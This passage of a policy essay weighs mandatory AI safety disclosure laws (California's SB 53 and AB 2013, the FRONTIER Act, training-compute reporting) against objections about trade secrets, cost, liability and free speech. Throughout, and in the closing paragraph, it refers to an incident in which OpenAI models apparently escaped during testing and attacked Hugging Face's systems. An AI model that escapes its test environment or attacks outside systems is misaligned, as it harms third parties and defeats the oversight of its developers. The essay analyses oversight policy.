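A mandate may discourage companies from publishing more than the legal minimum. In July, OpenAI published far more than California law required. It is hard to know whether it would have published as much if it could have pointed to a completed government form instead.

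### Comparable reports or flexible methods

If every developer reported the same things in the same way, readers could compare them. Partnership on AI found that developers report their environmental impacts differently and concluded that common standards are crucial. California similarly argues that AB 2013 helps people compare AI systems.

Requiring companies to cover the same topics isn't enough to make their disclosures comparable. California's training data law specifies 12 topics, but Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material and data from partners. xAI also names broad groups. A reader can learn that both companies used public internet data, but can't compare them in much more detail.

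One objection to more precise rules is that the science is immature. A law that fixed this year's tests would require developers to keep running them long after they had stopped being informative, as happened with Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's older cyber tests. California's legislature avoided this in SB 53. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

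The objection that mandatory disclosure would freeze testing methods is weak against SB 53 because the law is flexible, but that flexibility makes most disclosures hard to compare. Lawmakers could make them more comparable by standardising the reporting of basic facts while letting developers choose their tests. These facts could include the date testing finished, the number of testers, the version tested and the number of serious incidents, all of which mean roughly the same thing from year to year.

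### Evidence for later laws

In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks, and companies hold the evidence lawmakers are waiting for. A disclosure law is meant to resolve this dilemma by making companies reveal the evidence while letting them manage the risk in their own way. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach, known as "trust but verify".

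The argument depends on the evidence reaching government, but the Hugging Face attack did not trigger a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The Carnegie report accepts part of this criticism, since it calls for California to make sure that the state gets enough information about serious incidents. The report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

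Supporters of SB 1047, California's earlier bill, object that gathering evidence first wastes time. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress wrote to him that the risks it addressed were "hypothetical". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, told Mission Local that security planners prepare their response before an attack, and that Newsom's veto was a mistake. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

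Wiener may be right, but nobody can check how officials would have applied a bill that never became law. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the letter, said they did not regret opposing the bill.

### Secrets, attackers and costs

xAI has pressed the trade secrets objection hardest, in a lawsuit against California's training data law, AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In the appeal, xAI added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. It argues that forced disclosure amounts to the government taking its property.

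California replies that it asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to reveal. The district judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under the law, which suggests that a developer can comply without revealing much, though it may also suggest that the summaries contain little that is sensitive or useful. Requiring more useful detail would strengthen the trade-secret objection.

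Disclosure can help attackers. OpenAI's first statement did not name the software with the flaw. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor and named the product, Artifactory, a week later. Hugging Face closed the holes in its own systems before describing them. In both cases the danger came from publishing too early, and a short delay removed much of it. Delay helps less with information that stays dangerous, such as a method for making a pathogen.

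In a 2025 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI warned that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but that "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, it asked the state to add requirements. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told *Fortune* that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

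Kimura was mostly describing the cost of staff, monitoring and security, and so was OpenAI when it complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Writing a report costs much less than doing the work it describes. A start-up that already tests its models would pay little to publish the results, but one that doesn't would have to start testing or admit that it doesn't. Whether this burden is an unfair barrier or the purpose of the law depends on how dangerous the start-up's models are.

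### Liability and candour

When a law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove specific commitments from it. Admissions also become riskier, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests might help explain why companies publish so few risk tests.

OpenAI defended itself over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own clause ambiguous. This is the usual example of vague wording, but liability under SB 53 can hardly explain the clause, which OpenAI published in April 2025, about five months before Newsom signed the law. The episode shows how vague wording helps an accused company, which is a reason to expect more vague wording. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, with goals that are "not hard commitments", fits that prediction, although Anthropic gave a different reason for its main change.

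Lawmakers can discourage vague disclosures without removing liability for false statements. SB 53 already excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Lawmakers can also ask for facts that are hard to state vaguely, such as how many biologists a company consulted rather than whether it "may" consult them.

### Compelled speech

The US Constitution may limit how far states can go. When a government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, and the First Amendment applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might use:

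- Under **strict scrutiny**, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive this test.
- Under **intermediate scrutiny**, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than that interest requires.
- Under the ***Zauderer* test**, the state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

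Whether a court upholds a disclosure law depends heavily on how the judge classifies the disclosure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has reached quite different results in such cases.

| Case | What the law made companies disclose | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone warnings (2019) | That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
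| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How social media companies moderate hate speech, misinformation and other categories set by the state | Strict | Blocked |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 2026), own emissions | Greenhouse gases from the company's operations and purchased energy | Intermediate | Allowed for now |
| The same case, other emissions | Greenhouse gases from suppliers, customers and others | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
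| The same case, climate risk | How climate change might affect the company's business | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |

In *X Corp.*, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. California had gone further and made them address what the court called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

xAI (now SpaceXAI) wants the court to treat AB 2013 in the same way. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. As Loring (2026) points out, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal himself saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could still win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013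 remains in force.

*xAI v. Bonta* concerns training data, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling could nullify other AI disclosure laws. The brief described on the Knight Institute's page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) urges the court to use a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products.

#### What the climate ruling suggests for SB 53

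*Sanchez* may be the closest guide to how the court would treat AI safety reports. The majority accepted reports on a company's own emissions because they were factual and concerned its operations. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority objected to the climate-risk reports because they required companies to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a contested subject, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains.

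SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's release date, the fact that an incident happened and the involvement of outside testers are similar to emissions data. A summary of catastrophic risk is more like a climate-risk report, because the developer must make a prediction about an event that has never happened, using the state's definition of a catastrophe. California could answer that the developer is describing its own product and tests it has already run. This does distinguish the summary from a climate-risk report, but the difference might not be enough.

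A problem for supporters of mandatory disclosure is that METR learned the most about Anthropic by examining its reasoning about risk, and it is harder to compel companies to disclose their reasoning than to disclose facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts about products and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of disputed issues.

*Sanchez* also complicates the idea that disclosure is milder than direct regulation. The court rejected the climate-risk law partly because California could regulate emissions directly. By the same logic, a court could object to a law requiring AI developers to disclose their safeguards because the state could require the safeguards themselves.

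The judges also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. A state defending an AI law would want similar evidence, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

The ruling was preliminary and the panel was divided, so a larger panel or the Supreme Court may review it. A lower court must also decide whether the rest of the emissions law can remain in force without the part about suppliers. If it can't, the court could also strike down the reporting requirements that the judges were willing to allow. AI laws could likewise lose acceptable requirements because one goes too far.

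### Middle positions

Most of the existing laws are compromises, and the Hugging Face attack shows what each kind of compromise would have revealed.

**Telling only the government** protects secrets and gives officials details that a company could not responsibly publish. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, limits access to the state's reports on internal use even among its own staff. A confidential report on the attack would have let officials question OpenAI early, but Hugging Face might not have heard about it, and the public would have had no right to know. This option works best for the first days after an incident, followed by publication once the company has fixed the flaws.

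**Publishing with redactions** gives the public some information, but its value depends on who decides what to remove. OpenAI's July statements left out facts about the attack that the company later released. Under the state laws, OpenAI could probably have justified some of those gaps on security grounds without any official's agreement. The FRONTIER Act would let officials review disputed redactions in audit reports, which seems better than letting the company make the final decision.

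**Limiting duties to the largest firms** answers most of the objection about cost. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Newsom, however, had warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Both views are reasonable. A law for large firms would have covered OpenAI, which caused this attack, but as methods improve a small company may be able to build a model just as capable.

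Backing disclosure with an audit would have made the biggest difference. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the researchers did a good job but didn't really address OpenAI's organisational failures. An auditor with a legal right to the company's records could have asked what OpenAI noticed in May and who decided to carry on. The auditor would still have faced the practical problems of auditing, including the lack of an agreed standard.

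### A cheap disclosure: training compute

On 7 December 2026, Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, called on developers to publish how much computing power they use to train each model. Ritchie, one of the writers, argues that companies already know the figure and could release it the same day.

The number matters because AI improves both when developers use more computing power and when they find better methods. More computing power requires chips, data centres and electricity supply, which take time to build. Finding better methods has fewer limits, so progress could be much faster if methods are driving it.

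Suppose a new model performs as well as one trained with last year's methods and 24 times the computing power. If the developer used 12 times as much, better methods account for only a factor of two. If it used four times as much, they account for a factor of six. Outsiders can see the performance, but without the compute figure they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods.

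Ritchie reports that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that half of the models, including most of the leading ones, have no estimate. An error of that size can make it unclear whether a law applies. If researchers' estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations is 30 times too high, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24, below the thresholds in both the American and EU laws.

Publishing the number would take almost no staff time. But one reader, Kevin Lacker, replied to Ritchie that companies can count operations in different ways. A law would have to specify whether to include failed runs, reinforcement learning and the computing power used to generate training data. Google's worry about helping competitors applies here too, but a rounded figure would reveal less and still be far better than an estimate that may be off by a factor of 30.

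On balance, the case for publishing the figure is good. It describes the developer's own past operations, so a mandate would resemble the emissions reporting that the Ninth Circuit allowed. It contains no information about how to attack a model. But readers could learn little from it about whether a particular model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work, and a company could publish it and disclose nothing else.

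### What the companies want

OpenAI has changed its position the most. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, and the company lobbied against SB 53. On 21 August 2026, a month after its disclosure, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten security throughout development. These requests address the weakness that the attack exposed, since developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

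In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI may want safer competitors, a better reputation after the attack, or rules that its rivals will struggle to afford. It could have more than one of these motives, and none of them makes the proposal wrong. Because OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, it can still oppose whatever it dislikes in the final text.

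xAI has chosen the courts. Besides challenging California's training-data law, it sued in April to stop Colorado from enforcing a separate AI law, according to the privacy association IAPP.

### One national rule or many state rules

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of what the states have done. Its sponsors argue that Congress should set one standard because AI models cross state lines and companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard". Khanna also prefers federal regulation and has called for an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning.

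The state laws differ less than this suggests. California, New York and Illinois based their laws on one template, so a developer can write much the same documents for all three. California's bills for 2027 would widen the differences, so the sponsors' argument is stronger for future laws than for current ones.

One argument for state laws is that they are already in place. According to Goryachev, a commentator, OpenAI's policy team described its request to California as "reverse federalism" because states are regulating AI safety while no federal statute exists. The Carnegie paper expresses hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. If Congress overrode the state laws in early 2027, it would do so just as California's first annual incident report came due. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, but companies would then lose the single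 standard that attracts them to the bill.

A federal law could also repeat California's mistake. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report incidents only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped, so the company might not have had to report the attack under that bill either.
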